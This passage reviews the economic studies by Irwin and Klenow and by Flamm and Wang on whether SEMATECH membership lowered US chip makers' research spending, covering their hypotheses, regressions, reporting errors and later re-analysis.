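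Under the sharing hypothesis, the consortium removes duplicated research, so members can spend less for the same knowledge. This assumes that members aim for the same effective research as before, and Irwin and Klenow give a reason why they would. Dues depend on sales, so a member owes the same amount however much research it does. It still pays for all of its own research, and the last dollar it spends brings the same gain as before. It therefore has no reason to aim for a different level of knowledge. The argument also explains why SEMATECH needed compulsory dues. If members could contribute as little as they liked, each would try to rely on the others' contributions.

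The member's saving overstates the saving to the country, because taxpayers paid for half of the research. In the example, each member saves $18 million a year, but the government spends $10 million on each, so the country saves only $8 million per member. Irwin and Klenow found that members' spending fell by roughly 1.4 per cent of sales, which implies a usefulness of about 0.09. After subtracting the government's contribution, the country's saving is only 0.4 per cent of sales. On Irwin and Klenow's formula, most of the fall therefore reflects public money replacing private money.

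The assumption that members were equal also matters. The consortium's actual budget was about $200 million a year. With a usefulness of 0.1, this would have been worth $20 million to every member, whatever its size. For a firm with sales of $500 million, that is 4 per cent of sales. Dues would take 1 per cent, so the firm's total spending would fall by 3 per cent of sales. For a firm with sales of $5 billion, $20 million is 0.4 per cent of sales and dues are 0.3 per cent, so total spending would fall by only 0.1 per cent of sales. Large firms may have found the research more useful because, as Irwin and Klenow suggest, they had more influence over the programme. Even so, an average effect measured in per cent of sales could depend heavily on whether a study gives small members as much weight as large ones.

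### The commitment hypothesis

According to the commitment hypothesis, the consortium binds its members to fund research with large spillovers, which each firm would otherwise leave to others. Members would then have no such research of their own to cut, so their dues would add to what they already spend, as Webre's forecast assumed.

Irwin and Klenow reason that a member's total research spending can then rise by at most its dues, which are 1 per cent of sales. For SEMATECH as a whole, the limit is the $100 million a year that members contributed. Together, the two hypotheses allow any change from a rise of 1 per cent of sales to a fall of (28 × usefulness − 1) per cent of sales.

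The commitment hypothesis has an obvious weakness because membership was voluntary, and a firm that expects others to pay for research with large spillovers has good reason to stay out. Irwin and Klenow conclude that, on this hypothesis, SEMATECH could not have existed without the government's money and the early rule that gave members first access to new equipment. Membership is also a problem for the sharing hypothesis, because if every firm had found the research equally useful, all but the smallest should have wanted to join and collect the savings. Irwin and Klenow therefore have to assume that usefulness varied a lot between firms.

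A consortium can share work that members already do and also fund new research, as they acknowledge. Suppose half of the $280 million in the earlier example goes to tests that members had been running themselves, with a usefulness of 0.2, and the other half goes to work that none of them would have paid for. Each member cuts $28 million of its own research and pays $10 million in dues, so its total spending falls by $18 million. Sharing alone produced the same fall in the earlier example, but here half of the programme is new research.

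### Does a fall in spending show that a consortium needs no subsidy?

Irwin and Klenow took the fall in spending they estimated as support for the sharing hypothesis over the commitment hypothesis, although they noted that they had not tested the two directly. They then argued that sharing does not justify a subsidy, because firms that save money by pooling research have every incentive to do so without one. Flamm and Wang object to both arguments.

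Flamm and Wang object that a fall in members' research spending does not rule out commitment, because in models of rival firms a group that commits itself to joint budgets may cut its research if spillovers are small. This is logically right, but the simplest version of the objection is weak for SEMATECH, because the consortium gave members no control over one another's own research and increasingly paid for work with large spillovers. Irwin and Klenow face a more serious difficulty if the consortium mixed sharing with commitment. As Flamm and Wang also point out, a negative effect would then show only that any forces raising research were too weak to offset the savings from sharing. They would still expect a small consortium based purely on sharing to lower its members' research intensity, and they would regard that as a good result.

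Another objection is that consortium research and members' own research may be complements, meaning that joint research makes own research more profitable, rather than substitutes, as assumed, where one replaces the other. Flamm and Wang describe two companies that must each complete three preliminary projects before starting a project of their own. They give no figures, but some invented ones show how the argument works.

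Suppose that companies A and B both need the results of three preliminary projects, which cost $30 million in total. A's own project then costs another $40 million and brings in $75 million, while B's costs $50 million and brings in $85 million. Both companies require a return of at least 20 per cent. Working alone, A would spend $70 million for a return of 7 per cent, and B would spend $80 million for a return of 6 per cent, so neither goes ahead. If they split the cost of the preliminary projects, A spends $55 million and earns 36 per cent, and B spends $65 million and earns 31 per cent. Their combined research spending rises from zero to $120 million without any spillover or subsidy.

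Sharing groundwork lowers spending on projects that members would have done anyway. If A's project brought in $100 million, A would have gone ahead alone and spent $70 million, and splitting the groundwork would cut that to $55 million. Whether sharing raises or lowers research spending therefore depends on how many projects were just short of being profitable, and nobody measured this for SEMATECH's members.

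*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that run joint and own research side by side, and concludes that the two reinforce each other. The model is only a loose guide to SEMATECH, because joint research makes up between 20 and 80 per cent of total research in its two-firm version, whereas SEMATECH's dues came to roughly a tenth of what members had been spending on research.

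If the two kinds of research are complements, sharing need not reduce spending. Irwin and Klenow had conceded that the analysis would be more complicated if the two were not perfect substitutes. Their upper limit of 1 per cent of sales also becomes doubtful, because members could add new projects of their own on top of their dues. A rise in spending would therefore not have proved that commitment was at work. A fall would still mean much the same, because complementary projects push spending up, and something else must have pushed it down by more.

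Flamm and Wang also argue that Irwin and Klenow should have considered the entry of new firms. If a dollar of consortium research fully replaces a dollar of research at each of 14 members, a $10 million joint project saves them $140 million of their own research, and the industry spends $130 million less. The members' revenues stay the same, so their profits rise, which attracts new firms that also do research. If two newcomers each spend $30 million, the industry's spending is down by only $70 million, and its firms together have more effective research than before.

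The entry argument is a good reason to doubt that a fall in members' spending means a lasting fall in the industry's total, but the average member still spends less. Entry was probably also limited in SEMATECH's early years. New chip makers that wanted to manufacture needed expensive plants, and the consortium lost three members between 1988 and 1993.

The remaining dispute is about the subsidy itself. Flamm and Wang cite Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that an invention can be worth more to society than to its inventor even if nobody can copy it. Suppose an invention costs $10 million and has two possible users, one willing to pay $8 million and the other $4 million. It is worth $12 million in total, so it is worth making. But if the inventor has to charge both users the same price, it can earn at most $8 million, either by selling to one user at $8 million or to both at $4 million. The inventor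 will not go ahead without a subsidy, even though there is no spillover.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model contains a similar gap. As the spillover approaches zero in the earlier example, two firms planning separately each choose a cut in unit cost of 0.29, while the best choice for firms and buyers together is 0.33. The firms do too little because some of the benefit goes to their customers. The opposite can also happen. Economists after Arrow showed that firms racing for the same patent may spend too much, in which case a subsidy would make matters worse.

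Of Flamm and Wang's objections, this one most weakens the general claim that a consortium based on sharing never deserves public money. It does not justify SEMATECH's subsidy, and Flamm and Wang do not say it does. Irwin and Klenow's narrower point still stands, that firms do not need a subsidy merely to stop running the same test 14 times. They also accepted that benefits to non-members could justify public support. To defend the subsidy on these grounds, its supporters would have to identify research that members would not have paid for themselves and show that it was worth the cost.

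## Irwin and Klenow's comparison of members and non-members

In theory, SEMATECH could have led its members to spend either more or less on research. Nobody can observe what members would have spent without it, so Irwin and Klenow estimated this from the firms that did not join. They compared how research intensity changed in the two groups after the consortium opened, allowing for other differences between the firms.

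### Seventy-one firms, six of them members

Irwin and Klenow took their figures from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. They included every US firm in it whose main business was semiconductors and which reported its research spending, a total of 71 firms from 1970 to 1993. Most firms published accounts for only part of that time, so the data contain 689 firm-years (one firm in one year), an average of just under ten per firm.

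Only six of the fourteen founding members are in the sample: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron Technology, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The sample excludes companies such as IBM and AT&T because chips were one part of a much larger business. Four of the six count as members from 1988 through 1993, but LSI Logic and Micron count only through 1991 because they left in early 1992. The study's findings about membership therefore rest on 32 firm-years of membership.

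The 65 non-members were a mixed group. Flamm and Wang later sorted all 71 firms by what they made and found that only 11, the six members and five non-members, produced a broad range of chips. Of the other non-members, 27 made a narrower range of integrated circuits, 10 designed chips but had no factories, 11 made only simple devices such as single transistors, and 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. A firm without a factory has little use for manufacturing research, and its research budget may change differently from Intel's for reasons unrelated to SEMATECH.

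Company accounts do not list SEMATECH dues separately. Flamm and Wang learned from an interview at the consortium that members treated their dues as contracted-out research, so their reported research spending includes the dues. Irwin and Klenow's comparison therefore measures members' own research spending plus their dues. If that total fell, members must have cut their own research by more than they paid in dues.

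### Averages before and after 1988

| | Before 1988 | From 1988 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' research, % of sales | 10.5 | 11.4 | +0.9 |
| Non-members' research, % of sales | 7.4 | 11.3 | +3.9 |
| Members' research, % of assets | 12.2 | 11.4 | −0.8 |
| Non-members' research, % of assets | 7.9 | 11.9 | +4.0 |

Members' research intensity rose by 0.9 percentage points after they joined, while non-members' rose by 3.9. The "cut" in this study is the gap between what members spent and an estimate of what they would otherwise have spent. If their intensity had risen as much as non-members', it would have reached 14.4 per cent, 3 points above the actual figure.

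A gap of 3 points probably exaggerates the effect, because the group of non-members changed. Suppose ten firms each spend 7 per cent of sales on research, and five new firms then enter the industry and spend 19 per cent. The average rises to 11 per cent, although the original ten still spend 7 per cent. Irwin and Klenow suspected that something similar happened in the mid-1980s, when new firms may have spent a larger share of sales on research than the firms they replaced.

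### The regression

To deal with this, they fitted an equation to all 689 firm-years:

research intensity = a × membership + b × last year's research intensity + firm effect + year effect + age effect + remainder

Membership equals 1 in years when the firm belonged to SEMATECH and 0 otherwise, so the coefficient a is the estimated effect of belonging, in percentage points of sales. The remainder is what the other terms do not explain.

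The firm effect is a constant for each firm. It removes lasting differences, such as one company always doing more research than another, so each firm is in effect compared with its own usual level. The year effect is a constant for each year, shared by all firms, that accounts for booms, slumps and anything else that moved the whole industry together. Suppose a member's intensity rises from 10 to 11 per cent while that of established non-members rises by 2.4 points. Leaving the other terms aside, the 2.4 points count as the general trend, and the estimated effect of membership is 1 minus 2.4, or −1.4 points. A new firm that enters at 19 per cent does not distort the result, because its own constant accounts for its high level.

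For the age effect, Irwin and Klenow group firms into those up to two years old, those aged three to five and those that are older. Research takes time to produce sales, so a young company may have a large research budget but little revenue.

The equation includes last year's intensity because firms change their research budgets slowly, since they have engineers on the payroll and projects half finished. As Flamm and Wang point out, including it means that a measures only the first-year effect of membership. In one version of the published results, a is −1.30 and b is 0.43, so membership lowers intensity by 1.30 points in the first year. In the second year, 43 per cent of that drop carries over and is added to a new drop of 1.30, for a total of 1.86. The total eventually settles at 1.30 / (1 − 0.43), or about 2.3 points.

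Irwin and Klenow estimated the equation with and without weighting firm-years by the firm's assets. Without weights, Micron counts as much as Texas Instruments; with them, large companies dominate the results. Irwin and Klenow also ran both versions using only data from 1980 onwards.

### A fall of one to two points

| Years | Weighting | Effect of membership (points of sales) | 95 per cent interval |
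|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1993 | None | −1.30 | −2.3 to −0.3 |
| 1970–1993 | By assets | −1.02 | −1.7 to −0.4 |
| 1980–1993 | None | −1.83 | −3.0 to −0.7 |
| 1980–1993 | By assets | −1.84 | −2.8 to −0.9 |

These are the published estimates, but Flamm and Wang later found errors in how the article reported them. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors, and none includes zero. They are probably too narrow because they treat the 32 member firm-years as nearly independent observations, when an unusual run of years at one large member would affect several of those observations.

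The estimates are about half the size of the 3-point gap in the raw averages, so differences between firms and the arrival of new ones account for much of that gap. Weighting firms by assets changes the estimates little, which suggests that small members alone did not produce the result.

Irwin and Klenow also report, without printing the results, that their findings held up when they moved SEMATECH's start to 1987 or 1989, measured age differently, left out Intel or used an earlier edition of the database. They did publish estimates for research divided by assets instead of sales, which ranged from −1.0 to −1.5 points. Leaving out Intel is the most reassuring of these checks, since Intel was a large member and had an unusually successful decade afterward. But it leaves only five members, and none of the checks compares members with non-members that resemble them more closely.

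### Effects on non-members and the choice to join

As Irwin and Klenow stress, this kind of comparison shows only how members changed relative to non-members, because the year effects absorb any effect SEMATECH had on non-members. An estimate of −1.4 could mean that members cut their intensity by 1.4 points and non-members did not react. It could also mean that members cut theirs by 0.7 while non-members raised theirs by 0.7 to keep up, or that members cut theirs by 2.4 and non-members by 1.

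Some of SEMATECH's results reached non-members, which gave them reasons to change their own research spending. At first, the consortium licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, then to other American firms for a nominal fee. It later dropped that rule and the one-year wait non-members faced for equipment, but members kept a right to the first machines, which could put them six to nine months ahead. If the improved machines let non-members do less testing of their own, the study understates how much research spending fell.

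Firms also chose whether to join. A company that already planned to cut its research spending might have found a joint programme especially attractive, and its later cut would then look like an effect of membership. The firm effects remove only differences between firms that stay constant over the period, so they cannot correct for a cut that was already planned.

Irwin and Klenow tried to address this problem with an instrument, meaning something that influences whether a firm joins but has no other connection with its research intensity. They chose the firm's size, measured by its assets, because large firms had more to gain from SEMATECH in absolute terms and size was unrelated to research intensity before 1988. But size was a poor predictor of which firms joined. They also considered the range of a firm's products, since a diversified company can use more kinds of discovery, but found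 no suitable measure. The published estimates therefore rely on the firm effects alone.

### From 1.4 points to $300 million

Irwin and Klenow based their headline figure on 1.4 percentage points, a rough middle of their estimates, which they applied to 1991. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion that year and spent $2.2 billion, or 10.6 per cent of sales, on research. On this estimate, they would have spent 12 per cent, or about $2.5 billion, without SEMATECH. The difference is $300 million ($290 million before rounding). The whole sample spent $3.2 billion on research, so SEMATECH would have lowered the sample's total by about 9 per cent.

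The four estimates in the table put the fall in members' research spending at about $210 million to $380 million. The 95 per cent interval for the first estimate runs from roughly $70 million to $470 million. These are all first-year effects, but by 1991 SEMATECH had been open for more than three years. The published coefficients imply that research spending as a share of sales fell by 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points once firms had fully adjusted, or about $470 million to $580 million a year.

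The figure also covers only the six members in the sample. The study has no data on the other eight, which include IBM and Motorola. If they also cut their research spending, the total reduction across the consortium would be larger.

Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that the calculation assumes SEMATECH had no effect on any firm's sales. But faster sales growth could have lowered members' research intensity without any cut in research spending. Suppose the six members would have spent the same $2.2 billion on research in 1991 with or without SEMATECH. With sales of $18.3 billion, their research intensity would have been 12 per cent; with their actual sales of $20.7 billion, it was 10.6 per cent. Extra sales growth of 13 per cent over several years would therefore produce the whole estimated effect.

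The pre-1988 baseline could also mislead. Chip sales collapsed in 1985, and research budgets do not shrink as quickly as sales. If the slump hit members harder than the smaller, more specialised firms in the sample, members' ratio of research spending to sales would have been unusually high before 1988, and its return to normal would look like a cut in research. The estimates based on assets weaken this explanation, since assets vary less with the market than sales do, but firms that sell more also tend to build more plants, so assets partly follow sales.

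### What the estimate implies about duplication

Irwin and Klenow's formula gives a usefulness of 2.4/28, or about 0.09, if all members are equal, though they did not calculate this figure themselves. A dollar of consortium research would then have saved each member about 9 cents and all fourteen together about $1.20. If all fourteen had been running the same test, it would have saved them $14. On this calculation, most of SEMATECH's research replaced work that only one or two members would have done.

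That figure is probably too low for the firms in the sample, which were larger than the formula allows for. The six members averaged $3.45 billion in sales in 1991, and a pool worth 28 per cent of that would be $966 million, nearly five times SEMATECH's actual budget.

The same calculation in dollars gives a higher result. The six firms' total spending fell by about $290 million, and their dues came to at most $90 million, since no member owed more than $15 million. They must therefore have cut their own research by between $290 million and $380 million, or $48 million to $63 million each. Dividing the cut per firm by the consortium's $200 million budget gives a usefulness of 0.24 to 0.32, meaning that each dollar the consortium spent would have saved each of these firms about 24 to 32 cents.

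Measuring the saving in dollars also reduces the share that the subsidy can explain. With equal members, the formula attributes most of the fall in members' spending to public money replacing private money. In dollars, the Defense Department paid at most $100 million a year for all fourteen members, about a third of the $300 million that these six are estimated to have saved. If that estimate is right, most of the saving must have come from something other than the subsidy. The members may have cut duplicated work or dropped research that was worth doing, and spending figures cannot separate the two.

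### Profit, investment and productivity

Data on the firms' performance might distinguish between the two explanations for members' lower research spending. If members gained the same knowledge for less money, their profits should have risen while their productivity growth stayed the same. If they had given up valuable research, their productivity growth should eventually have slowed. Irwin and Klenow ran similar regressions for profit, investment and productivity, but the results were much less informative.

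Irwin and Klenow measured profit as sales minus the cost of labour and materials. Before 1988 it averaged 24 per cent of sales for members and 16 per cent for non-members. From 1988 on, the averages were 31 and 19 per cent. After the usual adjustments, membership appeared to raise profit by 5 to 7 per cent of sales, or by 2 to 5 per cent of assets.

Irwin and Klenow call the profit results broadly consistent with the sharing hypothesis, but the estimated gain is roughly four to five times what the hypothesis predicts. If members were only saving money by sharing research, their profits should have risen by as much as their research spending fell, or about 1.4 per cent of sales. Unless the estimate is far off, something else was also raising members' profits relative to other firms'. If that was higher prices or booming sales, it would also have lowered their research spending as a share of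 sales. The profit results therefore make it more likely that growing sales account for part of the $300 million.

The timing of changes in profits might still have helped to tell the two hypotheses apart. Sharing should have raised members' profits as soon as SEMATECH opened. Under the commitment hypothesis, members pay for extra research first and benefit later, so their profits should have dipped and then risen from 1989 or 1990. But Irwin and Klenow's results hardly changed when they moved the starting date anywhere between 1987 and 1990, so they could not tell when the gain began.

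Irwin and Klenow looked at investment because SEMATECH was by then paying suppliers to improve their machines. Members could get the improved machines first, and might have bought more equipment because they were getting greater reliability for the same price. Investment fell as a share of sales in both groups, from 17.1 to 15.6 per cent for members and from 10.0 to 7.3 per cent for non-members. The estimated effect of membership was positive but too small to distinguish from chance.

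Irwin and Klenow measured productivity growth by the growth of sales per employee, adjusted for changes in chip prices. Members' growth rose from 9.6 to 13.1 per cent a year, while non-members' fell from 9.2 to 8.9 per cent. However, growth varied so widely among firms that the regression could not confirm a benefit from membership. Estimates of the effect of membership ranged from slightly below zero to almost 6 percentage points a year. The margins of error were so large that the test could reliably detect only an effect of at least 7 points a year. It could easily have missed a moderate loss or gain of knowledge among members.

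### Other explanations for the industry's recovery

American chip makers' profits began to recover in 1988, just as SEMATECH was starting work. Irwin and Klenow name three developments other than the consortium that may explain most of the recovery. The dollar had lost much of its value, which made American chips cheaper abroad and Japanese chips more expensive in the United States. A trade agreement with Japan had reduced foreign competition. Microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, were also becoming more important than memory chips. This shift favored American firms, which led in microprocessors, over Japanese firms, which were strongest in memory.

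The timing also suggests that SEMATECH was not the main cause of the recovery in profits. New manufacturing research takes at least a year to improve productivity, and the consortium was still setting up its factory in 1988. Savings from shared research could have come sooner, but they would have been much smaller than the recovery.

The year effects remove the influence of these developments from the estimate of research spending only if members and non-members were affected equally. A cheaper dollar probably helped large exporters more than small specialised firms, and the shift to microprocessors favoured Intel and Advanced Micro Devices, both members. The regression has no term for either difference, so the estimated effect of membership would include any resulting difference in research spending.

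### What the fall implied for the subsidy

Irwin and Klenow became more careful about what their result meant. They wrote in a December 1994 working paper that they would "test" the commitment and sharing hypotheses, but changed the word to "examine" in the article published in 1996.

Later that year, Irwin and Klenow (1996) returned to the subject in *SEMATECH*, a short article for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They started from their earlier research on chip production, which had found that production costs fall steeply as a firm gains experience, and that most of what it learns stays inside the firm while a significant part spills over to others. The spillovers might justify public support for manufacturing research. Firms also have their own reason to form joint ventures, because each has kept knowledge that the others lack.

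Irwin and Klenow wrote only that the fall in members' spending "may reflect" more sharing and less duplication. If it did, members would have good reason to replace any money the government withdrew, so the subsidy would not be adding to total semiconductor research.

Klenow was blunter in *No Thanks For Sharing*, Reason's short magazine report on the working paper, which quotes him as saying that SEMATECH "is not worth the government money put into it". The study does not establish this, because doing so would require knowing what SEMATECH was worth to chip buyers and to firms inside and outside it. Irwin and Klenow describe their results as only a small step towards such an estimate. Reason also reported, correctly, that they had found no evidence of higher research productivity, but they had measured sales per employee, and too imprecisely to rule out a sizeable gain.

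The end of federal funding in 1996 was a rough test of whether members would replace the government's money. According to Flamm and Wang, members then paid more than they had before, so they evidently valued the work. But SEMATECH also cut its budget, so they replaced only part of the federal money. The subsidy had probably been funding some research that members would not pay for themselves, although their industry had recovered by the mid-1990s and they may have needed less research.

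## Flamm and Wang's re-analysis

Irwin and Klenow shared some of the data behind their 1996 article with Flamm and Wang. When Flamm and Wang ran the original code on it in a later version of the same statistics program, many of the results differed from the published ones. They then changed the comparison group and the estimation method, and extended the data to 1998. Most of their estimates still show a fall in members' research intensity, but the fall is clearly different from zero mainly when large firms are given more weight than small ones.

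### Errors in the published table

Flamm and Wang found that Irwin and Klenow's article had swapped the headings of its two sets of estimates, for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets. The article's own averages confirm this. Its regression table lists averages of 9.8 per cent under sales and 9.2 per cent under assets. But research averaged 8.0 per cent of sales over 427 firm-years before 1988 and 11.3 per cent over 262 firm-years from then on, or about 9.3 per cent overall. The same calculation for assets gives 9.8 per cent.

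The four estimates that the article gave for sales, from −1.02 to −1.84 points, are therefore for assets, and the other four, from −1.04 to −1.53, are for sales. The swap alone would hardly change the headline figure of $300 million, because the 1.4 points it is based on lie within both ranges.

The second error is more serious. For 1970 to 1993, the article printed an estimate of −1.04 points from the unweighted regression. When Flamm and Wang reran it, they got −0.01, with a standard error of 0.56. The standard error measures how far chance could move an estimate, and as a rule of thumb, an estimate is distinguishable from zero if it is at least twice its standard error. The estimate weighted by assets stayed at −1.53, although its standard error rose from 0.45 to 0.52. Applied to the six members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, the weighted estimate implies a cut of $317 million a year, and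 Flamm and Wang's unweighted estimate implies $2 million.

The printed and corrected figures have the same digits and standard error, so they differ only in where the decimal point falls. The corrected figure of −0.01 fits better with Flamm and Wang's other unweighted estimates, which lie between −0.68 and 0.07 for narrower groups of the same firms. They could still have misplaced the decimal point themselves, because −1.04 percentage points is −0.0104 when written as a fraction of sales. They do not report re-running the regressions that start in 1980, so the article's unweighted estimate of −1.51 for those years remains unchecked.

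Flamm and Wang had even more trouble reproducing the article's results on other subjects. The article reports the same average ratio of investment to sales for all 822 observations from the whole period as for the 558 from 1980 onwards, which they considered highly implausible. The apparent gain in members' profits therefore also deserves less confidence.

### What weighting by assets does

A regression finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared remainders. Weighting by assets multiplies each squared remainder by the firm's assets, so a firm with $5 billion in assets counts as much as 100 firms with $50 million each.

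Suppose that two large members, with assets of $5 billion each, cut their research intensity by 2 points compared with non-members, while four small members, with $500 million each, raise theirs by 1 point. The simple average change is zero. Weighted by assets, it is −1.5 points, because the two large firms own $10 billion of the $12 billion in assets. The figures are invented, but both averages are close to the real estimates. A weighted average can also rest on little evidence. If each firm's result is equally uncertain, the weighted average here is about as uncertain as a simple average of three firms.

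Both methods are valid, but the weighted estimate is the better basis for a total such as $300 million because it comes closer to describing a typical dollar of members' sales, whereas the unweighted one describes a typical member. Weighting also limits the influence of tiny firms, whose research intensity can vary greatly from year to year. But it makes the result depend on a few companies such as Texas Instruments and Intel, and anything else that changed their research intensity after 1988 would look like an effect of SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow's check without Intel reduces this concern somewhat.

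The gap between the two estimates fits the sharing hypothesis poorly. If all members found the research equally useful, small ones should have saved the most relative to their sales, but the estimates suggest the opposite. Large members may have found the programme more useful. LSI Logic and Micron, which account for a quarter of the firm-years of membership, both left early. Alternatively, the large members' sales may have grown faster than their research budgets.

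The two measures of research intensity also give different results once the headings are corrected. In the unweighted regressions, members' research fell by 1.30 points relative to assets but hardly at all relative to sales. A cut in research spending alone should have lowered both ratios. Only the ratio to assets would fall if members had expanded their plants faster than their sales, compared with other firms. Flamm and Wang did not publish a check of the asset regressions, so the −1.30 figure may be wrong.

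### Comparing chip makers with chip makers

The comparison is valid only if non-members faced similar conditions to members, but many of the 71 firms did not make integrated circuits. The list includes Kyocera, a large Japanese maker of ceramics and electronic parts, although Irwin and Klenow describe their sample as American.

Flamm and Wang started with the broad producers, a small group of companies that made a wide range of chips and included all six members. They then added makers of a narrower range of chips, and then firms that design chips but own no factories. At each step they tested whether the added firms followed the same pattern as the others, apart from the effect of membership. The narrower chip makers passed. The firms without factories passed in the weighted regressions but failed one version of the unweighted test. Makers of single transistors and similar devices failed,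 as did suppliers of materials and equipment, so Flamm and Wang left both groups out.

| Firms compared, 1970–1993 data | Weighted effect (standard error) | 95 per cent interval | Unweighted effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 firms | −1.53 (0.52) | −2.5 to −0.5 | −0.01 (0.56) |
| Broad producers only | −1.29 (1.14) | −3.5 to 0.9 | −0.21 (0.90) |
| Broad and narrower chip makers | −1.52 (0.55) | −2.6 to −0.4 | −0.68 (0.71) |
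| The same, plus firms without factories | −1.21 (0.52) | −2.2 to −0.2 | 0.07 (0.80) |

The weighted estimates barely change as the comparison group changes, so the unsuitable firms did not create the result. This is the strongest point in Irwin and Klenow's favour in the re-analysis. Based on 1991 sales, the three estimates with regrouped firms correspond to cuts of $250 million to $315 million a year in members' research spending.

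The comparison among broad producers is the closest but the least precise. Flamm and Wang count 11 of these companies in one place and 12 in another, leaving only five or six non-members for estimating what would have happened without the consortium. The resulting interval includes both a cut of 3.5 points and a rise of almost 1. Adding the 27 narrower chip makers halves the standard error, but only by making the estimate of the industry's general trend more precise, since the evidence on members still comes from the same six companies.

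None of the unweighted estimates in the table is distinguishable from zero. They don't rule out a moderate cut at the typical member, since the interval for broad and narrower chip makers runs from −2.1 to 0.7.

### Last year's spending and the firm effect

Flamm and Wang also objected to how Irwin and Klenow estimated their equation. The equation includes both a constant for each firm and the firm's research intensity from the previous year. Including both biases the estimates when the data follow each firm for only a few years.

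Suppose a firm's research intensity is 10, 14, 10 and 10 per cent over four years, and that the 14 was an accident with no effect on later years. The firm's average is 11, so its deviations from the average, which the regression uses, are −1, 3, −1 and −1. By raising the average, the accident puts a below-average year on each side of the high one, and the regression will produce a negative link between one year and the next where none exists.

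The estimate also comes out too low when there is a real link between years. A standard approximation puts the shortfall at (1 + b)/(T − 1), where b is the true share of intensity that carries over and T is the number of years of data. With ten years, roughly the average in this sample, a true value of 0.5 would produce an estimate of about 0.33. The weighted regression for broad and narrower chip makers gives 0.34. The bias should be smaller for the six members, which average about 17 years of data, but an error in this coefficient can also distort the estimated effect of membership in either direction.

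The carry-over from one year to the next also affects the long-run estimate. With a carry-over of 0.34, the first-year estimate of −1.52 points for broad and narrower chip makers implies an eventual fall of 1.52/(1 − 0.34), or about 2.3 points, equal to some $480 million a year on 1991 sales. Flamm and Wang report a standard error of 0.83 points for the long-run fall, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 3.9 points, or roughly $140 million to $820 million. If the true carry-over were 0.5, the same first-year effect would imply a long-run fall of 3 points.

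To avoid the bias, Flamm and Wang analysed changes from one year to the next. This method, called differencing, removes each firm's constant because it is the same in both years. But differencing also links each year's change to the previous year's, even if no research budget carries over, because an accident that raises intensity in one year increases that year's change and reduces the next. Flamm and Wang therefore replaced the previous year's change with a prediction based on instruments, which are variables that help to predict that change but should have no connection with the accident. Their instruments were research intensity from an earlier year and the firm's assets in the current year and the two years before it.

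With this method, the weighted effect for broad and narrower chip makers becomes 0.05 points, with a standard error of 1.15. The 95 per cent interval, from −2.2 to 2.3, includes both zero and the earlier estimate of −1.52. For broad producers alone, the effect is −1.16, with a standard error of 2.00.

The differenced estimate is less precise because it relies only on changes in membership. The six members joined in 1988 and two of them left in 1992, so the estimate depends on eight changes rather than 32 firm-years of membership. Six of the eight came when SEMATECH had barely begun work, so the test could largely miss a fall in members' research spending that built up over the next few years.

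Flamm and Wang describe their differenced estimates as inefficient but free of the original bias in large samples. They avoid that bias only if the instruments are valid, and a firm's current assets are a doubtful instrument because a boom in chip sales can lower the firm's research intensity and lead it to build new plants in the same year. The differenced results are therefore a good reason to trust the original standard errors less, but weak evidence that SEMATECH had no effect.

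### Five more years of data

Flamm and Wang extended the sample period to 1998, which nearly doubled the number of years in which firms could be SEMATECH members, and added 46 firms. They hoped the additional data would settle the matter, but the estimates became less stable.

In the weighted regressions, the first-year effect is now −2.28 points for broad producers, −2.25 with narrower chip makers and −3.70 with firms that own no factories. All three are more than twice their standard errors. But the long-run effect for broad producers is −8.7 points. Much of this comes from the high estimated carry-over, 0.74, which nearly quadruples the first-year effect. Members had been spending about 11 per cent of sales on research, so the long-run estimate implies that they would have spent almost 20 per cent without a consortium that cost them 1 per cent.

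The unweighted estimates range from +1.24 for broad producers to −6.53 for the largest group, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero by the usual test. The newly added firms probably make the estimates this imprecise. The typical residual was 2.7 per cent of sales in the original data on broad and narrower chip makers, but is almost 24 per cent in the extended data. A start-up that spends $20 million on research and sells $5 million worth of chips has a research intensity of 400 per cent, and a few such firms can produce residuals this large and hide an effect of one or two points.

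Weighting by assets reduces that problem but gives large companies more influence over the estimates. The added firms include Mitsubishi Electric, a Japanese conglomerate that also makes lifts and air conditioners. One company of that size can outweigh dozens of specialised chip makers, so the larger weighted estimates may partly reflect Mitsubishi Electric's research budget rather than any change at SEMATECH's members.

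Because SEMATECH had changed its programme so much, Flamm and Wang also let the effect of membership vary over time. They tested which neighbouring years they could group together and settled on four periods. The table gives the weighted effects in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in brackets.

| Period | Broad and narrower chip makers | The same, plus firms without factories | Broad and narrower chip makers, differenced |
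|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | −2.1 (1.8) | −2.1 (3.5) | −0.5 (1.5) |
| 1989–1992 | −2.3 (1.0) | −4.8 (1.9) | −1.4 (1.3) |
| 1993–1997 | −1.6 (0.7) | −3.0 (1.5) | −1.0 (1.3) |
| 1998 | −5.5 (0.9) | −6.3 (1.9) | −5.1 (1.5) |

If contracts with equipment suppliers led members to do more research of their own than the shared factory had, the effect should have become less negative over time. It shrank after 1992, but by less than the margin of error, so the estimates cannot show whether the change of mission affected members' spending. Flamm and Wang also chose the periods using the same data they used to estimate the effects, which makes the standard errors too small.

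The 1998 estimate is strange because it implies that members would otherwise have spent about 50% more on research, in a year when SEMATECH no longer had federal money and did less than before. Flamm and Wang write that none of the membership effects is significant after differencing, but their own differenced estimate for 1998, −5.1 with a standard error of 1.5, clearly is.

Flamm and Wang offer two tentative explanations. Research rose sharply as a share of sales across the industry in 1998, and members may have been able to "hang back" because they had already invested in the faster technology cycle, while other firms had to spend heavily to catch up. Foreign companies also joined that year, and their contributions may have spared the American members some expense, though these savings seem too small to account for 5 percentage points of sales. The first explanation is possible, but a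 simpler one is that world chip sales fell in 1998. If non-members lost a larger share of their sales than members did, their research intensity would have risen more even if nobody changed a research budget. One year of data is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The equipment suppliers

A fall in members' research would matter less if their suppliers were doing more research. American suppliers had their own organisation, SEMI/SEMATECH, which worked with the consortium and had a seat on its board. Flamm and Wang tested whether suppliers that belonged to SEMI/SEMATECH changed their research intensity relative to those that did not.

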